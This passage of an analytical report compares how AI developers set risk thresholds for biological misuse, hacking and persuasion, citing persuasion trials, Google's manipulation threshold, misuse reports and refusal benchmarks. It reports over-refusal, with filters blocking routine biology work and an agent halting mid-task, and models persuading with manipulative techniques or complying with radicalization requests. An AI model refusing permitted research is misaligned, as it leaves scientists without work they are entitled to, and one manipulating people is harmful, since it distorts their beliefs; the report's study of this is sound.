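The participants in these experiments were taking paid surveys and gave the model their attention. The median conversation in the first trial against human persuaders lasted 14 minutes. Few people would choose to discuss immigration policy with a stranger's chatbot for that long, and the 2025 paper calls this a critical bottleneck. The 2026 paper adds that messages differ much more in exposure than in persuasiveness, so exposure may matter more for mass persuasion.

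The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When 2,782 of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 participants rated their opinions again five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was the effect on donations after about four and a half months.

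Participants also heard from only one persuader about each issue. In an election, voters hear competing arguments from rival campaigns, journalists and friends. If both sides had equally good chatbots, much of the effect might cancel out.

Finally, the harm would be the sum of many small effects. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework counts deaths and financial losses "arising from a single incident". A campaign of a million short conversations has no such incident, and no single conversation does much damage. Even if the campaign changed an election result, investigators would struggle to prove it.

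### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign uses a chatbot in an election with 10 million voters. A full conversation moves a voter's opinion of the candidate by 10 points on average. If that shift lasts until election day, it changes the vote of two in every 100 people who had the conversation. The number of changed votes is then:

10 million × share of voters reached × share of the effect that remains × 2%

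| Share of voters reached | 15% of the effect remains | 40% remains | All of it remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 800 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| 50% | 15,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |

The 15% column roughly matches what the researchers found after several months, and the 40% column roughly matches what they found after one month. The last column represents a conversation just before the vote.

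The same chatbot changes anywhere from 300 to 100,000 votes. If the candidate would otherwise lose by 20,000, slightly more than 10,000 people need to switch sides, since each switch narrows the gap by two votes. The chatbot could therefore be irrelevant or decisive. Doubling the model's persuasiveness would only double the number of votes changed, whereas reaching half the voters instead of 1% would multiply it by 50.

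A persuasion experiment measures only the 10-point effect. Follow-up surveys can estimate how much of that effect remains, but the share of voters reached depends on the campaign. The two in 100 may be the least certain number, because the petition experiments found so little connection between changing opinions and changing behavior.

OpenAI and Anthropic set thresholds for biology even though it has similar gaps between a test score and an attack, so the gap cannot be the whole reason that persuasion has no threshold. One difference is that a single successful biological attack could be catastrophic, so a developer can worry about a model that helps only a few people. A political chatbot that reaches only a few people is unlikely to matter unless those people hold unusual power.

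### Google's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has shown that a company can write a threshold for persuasion. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the threshold on September 22. It is one of the company's critical capability levels, which mark abilities that could create a heightened risk of severe harm without additional safeguards.

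Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the persuasion level if somebody could misuse its conversations to shift what people think and do, both "systematically and substantially", in specific high-stakes situations. It must also be reasonable to expect additional harm "at severe scale". The framework still labels the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

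The definition gives no figure for how far opinions must move or how many people must change their minds. But Google's threshold for CBRN weapons is just as general. It covers help to attackers with low to medium resources that results in additional expected harm, also at severe scale. Google evidently did not think it needed a way to convert shifts in opinion into damage before writing a threshold.

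Google's written policy attaches consequences to the threshold. Google sets a lower "alert threshold" to detect when a model may soon reach the critical level. If a model crosses it, Google analyzes the risk further and prepares a response. If the model reaches the critical level, Google may release it only after an internal body has reviewed a detailed safety argument and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

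Google also recommends the same protection against theft of the model's weights for manipulation as for CBRN weapons and hacking. It advises against more burdensome measures for manipulation because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. Neither reason depends on how easy manipulation is to test.

### What Google has found

The first results appeared in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In a study of 610 people in the UK, some participants talked with a Gemini model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards arguing for one side. On most measures, Gemini changed beliefs and behavior significantly more than the flashcards did. But Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more effective than its predecessor, and Google reported that the results did not approach the alert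 threshold.

Google expresses these effects as odds ratios. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026), the highest ratio for a change in belief was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 20% of the people who read the cards changed their minds, a ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% of those who talked with Gemini did. Google does not state the alert threshold alongside either result, so readers cannot tell how close 3.6 is to it.

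Google could run this experiment itself with Gemini 3 Pro, whereas for laboratory biology it relied on preliminary results from an outside trial of an earlier Gemini model.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and extends it to 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or health supplements. The researchers invented the investment funds and supplements because causing real harm would be unethical. Google DeepMind (2026) calls these evaluations a foundation for how it tests its models.

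They also counted manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the conversations about public policy. Gemini 3 Pro used at least one in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. But using these techniques more often did not consistently make the model more persuasive. This is inconvenient for developers because software can count the techniques, but measuring their effect requires people.

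The results also differed between topics and countries. In the health experiment, people who talked with a model not instructed to manipulate were *less* likely to strengthen their existing belief than people who read the cards. Participants in India usually responded differently from those in the UK and US. Google's British study for Gemini 3 Pro is therefore weak evidence about how the model would affect voters elsewhere.

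*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can ethically test only safe substitutes for misinformation campaigns, as for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Google still treats manipulation less thoroughly than biology. In April 2026 it added a lower set of levels for harms that are significant but not severe. The new levels cover CBRN weapons and the risk that a model might undermine human control, but not manipulation or hacking. Google says it may add others as it learns more about the threats.

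The threshold has not come with stricter refusals either. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalization. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, although neither company had a threshold for manipulation. Google had one, but its Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request without being tricked.

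### A test that needs no people

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, uses a much cheaper test. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company measured harmful manipulation with a game called MakeMeSay, which OpenAI developed. One model tries to get another to say a secret codeword without using the word itself. It loses if the other model guesses the word or has not said it after 15 turns. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against an older Grok model, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion, since it did badly at such a simple task.

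This reasoning is unsound because the game doesn't test a skill that political persuasion requires. Tricking a chatbot into saying a word has little to do with giving a voter a lot of plausible facts. Grok 4.20 was one of the six models in the trials against human persuaders, and as a group those models beat every class of human.

xAI's test is a clear example of the streetlight effect, since the company relied on an automated game when experiments with people were available. But here a convenient test led the developer to worry less about a risk. The streetlight explanation usually assumes that convenient tests attract safeguards.

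### What the EU's code asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign must explain how they assess and reduce such risks and how they protect their models from theft.

Under its governance framework, which is its public summary for the code, OpenAI identifies and analyzes risks and decides before release whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards or does not release the model. It also has procedures for investigating serious incidents and reporting them to regulators.

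Google announced its manipulation threshold two months after the EU published the code. The code may have encouraged this, although Flynn and colleagues say the threshold builds on the company's own research. Interest also extends beyond companies preparing for EU rules. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among the seven areas of risk it assesses.

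OpenAI and Google had access to much the same public research on persuasion, but Google wrote an exploratory threshold and OpenAI set no tiers. The difficulty of measurement alone cannot explain this difference.

The legal definitions may make the problem harder. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code and the EU's AI Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. Before release, a developer can observe a model's behavior much more reliably than its effect on society. Akbulut and colleagues would therefore also count an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm, even if it fails. A developer could write a threshold for such attempts without estimating any effect on votes, but it would cover behavior that falls far short of a catastrophe.

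### Leaving persuasion to monitoring

The election example partly supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release over testing before release. Exposure can affect the result more than any other factor, and a developer can observe exposure only once people are using the model.

A filter for persuasion would face the same problem as one for hacking, because a charity, a political party and a foreign intelligence service could all ask for the same persuasive message. Blocking persuasion in general would also stop small charities and activist groups from using models to compete with richer rivals, one of the benefits that the 2026 paper on expert persuaders describes.

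The main objection is that monitoring finds only the campaigns that someone recognizes. An operator can spread requests over many accounts, each of which looks like an ordinary user with strong opinions. If a developer detects few campaigns, there may be few, or the rest may be well hidden. The targets are also unlikely to report them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

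An operator could also avoid the large developers. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model then chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as that of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The second model was also a version of GPT-4o, so this setup still depended on OpenAI. But an operator could presumably train an open model to choose the replies and run the whole system privately.

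Relying on monitoring also means that the developer must monitor itself. A company that controls a widely used model can decide which political positions the model will argue for, and is unlikely to report its own choices as an influence operation. Outside researchers could test the model for political bias with the same kind of experiment they use to measure persuasion.

Testing before release cannot find a hidden campaign either, so it cannot replace monitoring. But a developer could use it to measure how much more persuasive a new model is than the last one, and so decide how closely to monitor its use. Testing may be the only option for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because that developer will not see most of the conversations that follow.

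## Whether severity explains the pattern better than measurability

The obvious alternative to the measurability explanation is that developers guard most closely against the misuse that could kill the most people. Google DeepMind (2025) says its framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity", and Anthropic and OpenAI give similar accounts. Such statements are easy to make, so the argument behind them matters more.

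### Why developers put a pandemic first

In its 2025 essay on biological risk, Anthropic conceded that prioritizing this risk is "not necessarily intuitive", since people could misuse general-purpose chatbots in many other ways. It gave two reasons for the priority. A virus can spread far beyond an attacker's target, unlike weapons with local effects. Biotechnology has also removed some of the practical obstacles to an attack, because synthetic DNA has become cheaper and laboratory kits and equipment are easier to buy. Neither reason concerns ease of testing. Anthropic described the danger as "low-probability/high-impact" and admitted that its own staff disagree about how large it is.

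Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the ability and the desire to cause mass death rarely occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague probably has a PhD, a career and a lot to lose, while most people who want to kill at random lack the skill and discipline. A chatbot that could guide an ordinary person through the whole process would break this pattern.

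Amodei ranks hacking lower because it is much less likely to kill people and because defenders have some hope of keeping up. He sees no matching gain for defenders in biology. A pathogen spreads by itself, whereas detection, vaccination and treatment require quick organization across whole populations. AI can help biological defenders too, as Anthropic's crop-disease exercise suggests, but vaccinating people takes longer than installing a software update.

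The argument depends heavily on how much weight a company gives to the worst case. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, define expected harm as:

attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The estimate for hacking starts from a worldwide cybercrime cost of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biology, the nearest figure comes from Parry and colleagues, whose forecasters gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. If such an outbreak did exactly $1 trillion in damage, the expected cost would be $3 billion a year. At the same probability, a $20 trillion pandemic would raise it to $60 billion.

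The comparison is crude because the cybercrime figure includes spending on defense, neither figure isolates what AI adds, and money is a poor measure of deaths. Still, it suggests that biology would not come first if companies ranked risks by average yearly cost. Their safety frameworks are meant for rare disasters that kill huge numbers of people, and biology ranks first among those.

### Thin evidence and rare attacks

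Critics have questioned whether AI adds much to the biological danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the research then available did not support the popular fears. It found four studies of whether language models help people plan an attack. One had no internet-only group for comparison. RAND and OpenAI found no significant benefit, and Anthropic reported a minor one without making clear whether it was statistically significant. No study connected better information to success in the later steps of an attack.

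That review is now out of date. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that by April 2025 OpenAI had reversed its assessment and considered its models close to high risk. Later trials found large benefits on written and computer tasks, though not in the laboratory.

But the review still matters for the streetlight explanation, because it shows that the measurements in 2024 were mostly reassuring. OpenAI nevertheless kept its biological thresholds, and Anthropic published plans for stricter safeguards that October. Test results alone would have given the companies little reason to do this, so they were evidently acting on what they expected future models to do.

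*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that threat assessments overestimate the importance of explicit knowledge and underestimate that of tacit knowledge and the work of integrating the stages of a weapons program. This criticism is closer to the streetlight explanation, because explicit knowledge is the easiest kind to put in a question test. Moulange, the biosecurity specialist, thinks recent results are eroding the barrier of tacit knowledge. He told 80,000 Hours about AI-designed bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) that worked better than the best natural ones. This is impressive design work, but it does not show that a beginner could do the laboratory work.

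Another objection is that attackers rarely want biological weapons. The experienced biosecurity professionals interviewed for Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* described them as hard to make and bad as weapons. An attacker cannot aim a virus or control when it spreads. Bombs, guns, chemical weapons and cyberattacks suit almost any purpose better, and AI makes planning those attacks easier too. The 2001 anthrax letters are the only bioterrorist attack since the 1980s to have killed anyone. There have been few attacks so far even though CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that the cost and expertise needed to develop biological weapons have been falling sharply for nearly a century.

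Amodei says the best objection to his view is that attackers may not choose to do what models make possible. He would even bet that an attack won't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible. But he replies that a motive to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once".

The historical record cannot settle this. If fatal attacks with a contagious agent happened randomly at a constant rate, 40 years without one would still be statistically compatible with a rate of about one every 13 years. The rate could also be close to zero, and AI could change it. So the rarity of past attacks does not limit how bad the worst case could be. But Amodei's reply applies to any catastrophe, so ranking biology above the others also requires some estimate of probability.

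Such estimates are mostly guesswork. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the resources and skill to misuse a viral genome. One put the number in universities at 6,000 to 10,000 and the other at 40 to 70. Anterola and colleagues point out that researchers can check every part of a hacking estimate against recorded attacks, but no part of a biological one. This weakens the severity argument, but it is also a problem for the streetlight explanation, because developers have set their firmest thresholds where harm is hardest to measure.

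### What Anthropic found its users doing

Evidence from actual use is now available as well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's September threat report, describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development:

- A grant application proposed making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible. Anthropic's filter blocked the requests, and the platform behind them later sent such requests to other companies' models.
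- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help.
- Claude Opus 5 drafted a grant application about how poxviruses evade the immune system in about an hour. The filter allowed it, since the proposal focused on weakening the virus.
- A researcher built a catalog of venom molecules and a system for optimizing them, with stated medical aims.
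- Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national program and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

The filter mostly did not interfere with the last two projects, as Anthropic had intended, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. The people in all five cases were working scientists, several with links to state programs, which supports Sørensen's view that developers worry too much about untrained users.

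The cases do not show that anyone was building a weapon. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, refers to "several potential plots", but Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It presents the cases as evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats" but of sensitive research by state-linked users who evade its controls. The cases also lack a comparison group, so they provide little evidence of how much Claude helped.

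The evidence from use also has a streetlight effect, because what Anthropic found depended on where it looked. It found the chikungunya case because the filter blocked a request. A separate 30-day search found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search covered only activity associated with adversarial state institutions, so it could not have found a lone novice in a country where Claude is legally available.

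The same report describes far more visible harm from hacking than from biological misuse. A Russian espionage group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from one government agency in North Africa, and criminals reached the data of roughly 200 organizations through a single software company. The biological cases have no known victims. If developers put the most effort where they could observe and count harm, they would have prioritized hacking.

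Anthropic also responds to misuse it discovers in domains without a threshold. It found several groups using Claude to develop conventional weapons, including a cell in Yemen that test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. The company recently launched filters for high-yield explosives and weapons development, although its policy has no threshold for either.

### The seven cases side by side

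| Case | Ease of testing | Link from proxy to harm | Severity claimed | Threshold | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Tests must be possible | Must be close, but no standard | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biology and chemistry, hacking, self-improvement | Required at High |
| Anthropic's policy | Not a condition | Left to judgment | Existential or global | Only chemical and biological misuse | ASL-3 protections |
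| Biology question tests | Cheap and quick | Weak, knowledge only | Pandemic | Scores help decide whether a model is near one | Precautionary filters |
| Human trials in biology | Days on paper, over a year in a laboratory | Better, but omits motive and access to materials | Pandemic | Written trial helped trigger ASL-3 | Precautionary filters |
| Weapons filters | Easy | Attacks prevented unknown | Mass casualties | Follow the biological threshold | Narrow filters with few false alarms |
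| Hacking | Easy, but increasingly expensive | Weak, depends on defenders | Large losses, fewer deaths | OpenAI and Google, not Anthropic | Filters, restricted access, vetting |
| Persuasion | Easy | Very weak, depends on exposure | Disputed | Google only, exploratory | Monitoring and usage rules |

Safeguards match the claimed severity of a risk better than they match how easy it is to test. Persuasion is among the easiest risks to test but has the fewest thresholds, while biology has firm thresholds even though its most realistic trials are slow. Proxy measures are only weakly linked to actual harm in almost every area, so developers clearly do not wait for a good measure of harm before acting.

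That match is not conclusive. Most of the seven cases concern biology, and they overlap, so they are not independent tests. The severity column also mostly records developers' own claims. The three predictions from the start of this inquiry are a better test because they would come out differently under the two explanations.

### Do developers demote severe risks they cannot test?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked nuclear weapons as a risk in 2023. OpenAI later demoted them partly because it could not fully study the risk, as we would expect if developers favored risks that are easier to measure. But the difficulty of obtaining fissile material could justify the same choice without any measurement bias.

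OpenAI's other changes do not consistently favor testable risks. OpenAI also made long-range autonomy and autonomous replication Research Categories, although the beta version of its framework had tracked model autonomy. But it kept a threshold for AI self-improvement, which is at least as hard to measure, and removed persuasion, which researchers can test easily. Anthropic has a threshold for sabotage by misaligned AI despite its doubts about the tests.

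Regulation complicates the picture further, since OpenAI covers nuclear weapons and harmful manipulation in its 2026 governance framework because the law requires it.

The prediction therefore gets limited support, from one ambiguous example at one company.

### Does a new measurement shift effort by itself?

The response to hacking in 2026 looks like such a shift. OpenAI compared its new controls on Astra with the steps it took in June 2025, when its models approached the High threshold for biology. But the danger had changed along with the test results, and the breach of Hugging Face gave OpenAI another reason to act.

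The Virology Capabilities Test may be a better example, because it revealed an ability that models already had. SecureBio published the test in April 2025 and showed that a model released 14 months earlier outscored the median virologist. OpenAI was warning that same month that its models were close to the High threshold, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May. The timing suggests that the new measurement mattered.

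However, a company that cared only about severity would have reacted to that news too, and Anthropic had planned its safeguards months before. Measurements affect when developers act and which models they restrict, but neither episode shows that a measurement made a company care about a risk it had ignored.

### Do developers keep running tests that no longer tell them anything?

OpenAI's use of two possibly saturated biology tests on Astra is weak evidence for the streetlight explanation. Rerunning an old test takes little effort and allows a comparison with earlier models. OpenAI was treating Astra as High in biology anyway, so a saturated test could not give false reassurance at that level. OpenAI's harder tests and the laboratory trial that Anthropic helped fund count against the explanation's prediction.

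The evidence of a streetlight effect is better within biology. Anterola and colleagues divide the path to an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Existing tests mostly cover planning and some of the technical knowledge needed to modify a pathogen. No generally accepted tests measure what AI adds at the later stages, such as turning a pathogen into a usable weapon and releasing it, although the practical barriers there may matter most. Anterola and colleagues found no biology test that was unsaturated, accepted across companies and relevant to the whole path. For hacking, they thought one cyber range met all three conditions.

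Safety explains part of this gap, since researchers cannot rehearse releasing a dangerous pathogen. But it does not explain why so many of the newer tests are still computer tasks. The third prediction therefore does not explain why developers chose biology, though a milder version of it describes how they study it.

### Severity first, measurability second

Both explanations could be partly right. Severity might determine which risks a company considers, and measurability might then determine which of those get thresholds. OpenAI's five criteria nearly state this as a rule, since under them OpenAI demotes severe risks it cannot test and excludes testable risks that are not severe enough.

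The severity explanation fits OpenAI's treatment of biology and nuclear weapons, and of persuasion if one accepts OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It also explains why testable risks such as persuasion can lack thresholds, which ease of measurement alone cannot explain. It fits AI self-improvement less well, because OpenAI tracks that risk even though it is hard to measure.

Anthropic fits the mixed account poorly. Anterola and colleagues could propose a provisional minimum threshold for hacking from public evidence, but for biology they could only describe what evidence such a threshold would need. If measurability decided which severe risks got thresholds, Anthropic should have a threshold for hacking before one for biology, but its policy does the reverse. In April 2026 the company wrote that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes its lower biological threshold, yet it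 kept that threshold.

Anthropic's trials of written plans are similar. According to Anterola and colleagues, access to Claude raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 with Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5. Both were below the twofold increase Anthropic had set in advance as a warning level, but it applied ASL-3 safeguards to both models. Amodei describes the evidence from mid-2025 more strongly, saying that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas, but scores for written plans cannot establish this. Anthropic's concern seems to have influenced its reading of the measurements at least as much as it resulted from them.

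Cost is another reason not to treat measurability as the deciding factor. Amodei writes that the biological filters take up close to 5% of the cost of running some models, and worries that competitors could save money by removing theirs. That Anthropic pays this is some evidence that its concern about biological weapons is sincere. But a strict threshold for hacking could cost the company far more in lost business.

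The mixed account therefore describes OpenAI's written rules fairly well, but the industry less well. OpenAI could make this account easier to check by stating which of its five criteria nuclear risk fails. If nuclear risk fails only on measurability, OpenAI has set no threshold for a severe and plausible risk because it cannot test for it. If nuclear risk also fails on plausibility, the best example of a streetlight effect between kinds of weapon mostly disappears.

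## What a measurement bias would cost

If developers put too much effort into biological safeguards because biological risks are easy to test, most of the resulting harm falls on victims of hacking or propaganda. The amount of harm depends on how much damage each kind of misuse could do, which is also the hardest thing to measure. A small model with invented numbers shows how much the harm changes with the damage assumed for each kind of misuse.

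### Dividing 30 units of effort

In a simple model, a developer has 30 units of effort to divide between biology, hacking and persuasion. Each domain has a potential harm, H, the damage misuse would do if the developer made no effort there. Spending x units on a domain reduces its harm to H × exp(−x/10), so every seven units roughly halve the remaining harm. The developer wants to minimize the total harm across the three domains.

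One more unit of effort always removes about a tenth of the harm left in a domain. The developer therefore does best by moving effort toward whichever domain has the most harm left, until all three have the same amount left. If H is 100 for biology, 60 for hacking and 40 for persuasion, this happens when 22.9 is left in each. A developer drawn to biology might instead put 24 units into biology, 5 into hacking and 1 into persuasion.

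| H for biology | Effort on biology, hacking, persuasion | Harm left | Excess over the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.8, 9.6, 5.6 | 68.6 | None |
| 100 | 24, 5, 1 | 81.7 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 29.1, 0.9, 0 | 149.3 | None |
| 1,000 | 24, 5, 1 | 163.3 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 14.8, 9.6, 5.6 | 274.3 | 84% |

When H for biology is 100, the concentrated split wastes effort, because the 24th unit of effort on biology removes about 1 unit of harm, while a second unit on persuasion would have removed 3.4. When H for biology is 1,000, the same split puts too little effort into biology.

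The split of 24, 5 and 1 is almost exactly right if H for biology is 400. An outsider who sees only that split therefore cannot tell whether the developer is biased or believes that biological misuse could do ten times as much damage as persuasion.

Uncertainty can also justify concentrating on one risk. A developer that thought 100 and 1,000 equally likely would do best to spend 26.1 units on biology, 3.9 on hacking and nothing on persuasion, because neglecting biology would do so much harm if the higher figure were right. The same reasoning would favor hacking or persuasion if their worst cases were as bad.

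In the model, effort works equally well against every risk. If it worked half as well against persuasion, with H for biology back at 100, the best split would give persuasion about 1.5 units instead of 5.6. A developer might therefore neglect a risk because there is no good safeguard against it, even if there is a good test for it.

### From a trial result to expected deaths

To choose between figures like 100 and 1,000, a developer needs a way to estimate harm from test results. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI, Righetti (2025) tries to do this for one scenario. An individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organization, releases a virus that kills more than 10,000 people.

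Righetti imagines two worrying trial results for a future model. In the first trial, which is randomized, the model raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory by 10 percentage points. In the second, graduates using the model write attack plans that expert judges consider satisfactory. Righetti then calculates expected deaths by multiplying six factors. The table gives Righetti's main estimates for graduates and a rating of the evidence behind each factor.

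| Factor | Before | After | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates with enough money | 20 million | 20 million | High |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% | Low |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles | Unchanged | Unchanged | Medium |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million | Low |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | Low |
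| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |

The laboratory trial informs only the second row. Greater laboratory success multiplies the risk from graduates by 11, and an assumption that more of them would try doubles it, for a 22-fold rise in total. Righetti found that experts disagreed strongly about both laboratory success and motive, and that no public estimate existed of how often an attack would become an epidemic, so these three inputs are largely guesses. Nobody has deliberately started a pandemic, so the number of deaths gets a high rating only because researchers know a lot about natural ones.

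When Righetti adds biology PhDs and people without science degrees, the estimated yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000 (90% range 1,200 to 305,000). Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave a median of 8,000, which is close to Righetti's estimate. Their estimates are not independent, however, because they were responding to Righetti's analysis.

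The top of Righetti's range is about 250 times the bottom. In the allocation model, a tenfold change in H for biology was enough to change the result from too much effort to too little. Righetti's estimate also leaves out state programs and larger groups, so the total biological risk could be higher.

Righetti estimates that only about a third of the people who would spend a month on such a project would keep going for three months, and 8% for a year. In a survey Righetti used, the median respondent thought a graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year. Most novices would therefore give up before they learned enough, so a model would have to speed them up a great deal to change the overall risk much.

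### Weak proxies for safety

Developers that rely on weak proxies can overestimate or underestimate a risk. The question-based tests of 2025 probably exaggerated what novices could do in a laboratory, while xAI's codeword game gave false reassurance about persuasion. Tests of safeguards have the same problem, because their simplest measure, how often a model refuses, is also a weak proxy.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set, only the target changed. In one set, the models had to design a molecule that binds to a human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin. The models' refusal rates on the same requests ranged from almost zero to about 95%.

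Weidener and colleagues scored each model by subtracting the share of harmless requests it refused from the share of dual-use requests it refused, so that a model could not score well by refusing everything. A perfect score is 1. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, although it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and refused no more of the dual-use requests than they did.

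This score is an imperfect measure because many dual-use requests are legitimate, and a developer might reasonably want its model to answer them. Fifteen other requests were a clearer test because they openly asked for help causing harm. All four Anthropic models and Grok 4.20 refused every one, while Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts. A model that rarely refuses biologists may therefore also rarely refuse attackers.

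### The burden on biologists

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the company refined the filter. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that harmless requests set off the filter and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

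In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules, and in its tests the new rules sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5. The change mainly helped students, doctors and people with medical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

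The loss to biologists may be substantial. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, designed proteins to bind to 12 targets, and nearly 50% of the designs worked. The typical success rate is 10% to 15%. Fable 5.1, the public version, sends such work to weaker models.

The problem extends beyond one company. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 routine tasks from published research with 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when developing antivenom. One hazardous task was to produce an unnamed protein that a model could recognize as a toxin only by examining an attached file.

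Across 16 combinations of models and software, refusal rates were 7% to 74% for the routine tasks and 1% to 62% for the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the developer's filter, which blocked the request before the model could examine the data. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined only 4%.

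These figures do not show how often filters fail in ordinary use. The routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", while the researchers wrote the hazardous ones to avoid such words, so a filter that reads only the request was bound to do badly. Wintermute and colleagues also accept that a cautious developer might refuse some of the routine tasks. Half of the 16 researchers work at LatchBio or American Wetware, which would presumably benefit from fewer refusals. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware says that when using frontier AI for bioengineering in May 2026, "my daily experience is one of frustration". LatchBio adds that current refusals disrupt legitimate work and reduce trust in AI tools for biological research.

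A single refusal can also stop a long automated task. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of steps, a 20-step task has a 36% chance of finishing. For the same reason, a filter that misses many harmful requests can still be useful against attackers whose projects take many steps. A researcher's post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, describes leaving Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to work overnight before a deadline in August and finding that it had stopped with a warning about biological research. This is one user's account, but it fits the pattern in the tests.

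Both companies have responded by vetting users. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organizations to apply with details of their work and intended uses. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The program had enrolled its first participants by September, when only US organizations could use Mythos 5.1. Such programs suit established laboratories better than independent researchers or scientists in other countries.

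Developers can also test whether their filters make the right distinctions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test that sorts requests into three groups: those a model should refuse no matter who asks, those it should answer only for verified researchers, and harmless ones it should always answer.

This burden could have causes other than measurement bias. If a pandemic is likely enough, blocking some useful research could be justified. But the refusal studies can't show whether it is, because they measure blocked requests, not delayed discoveries.

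### Late preparation elsewhere

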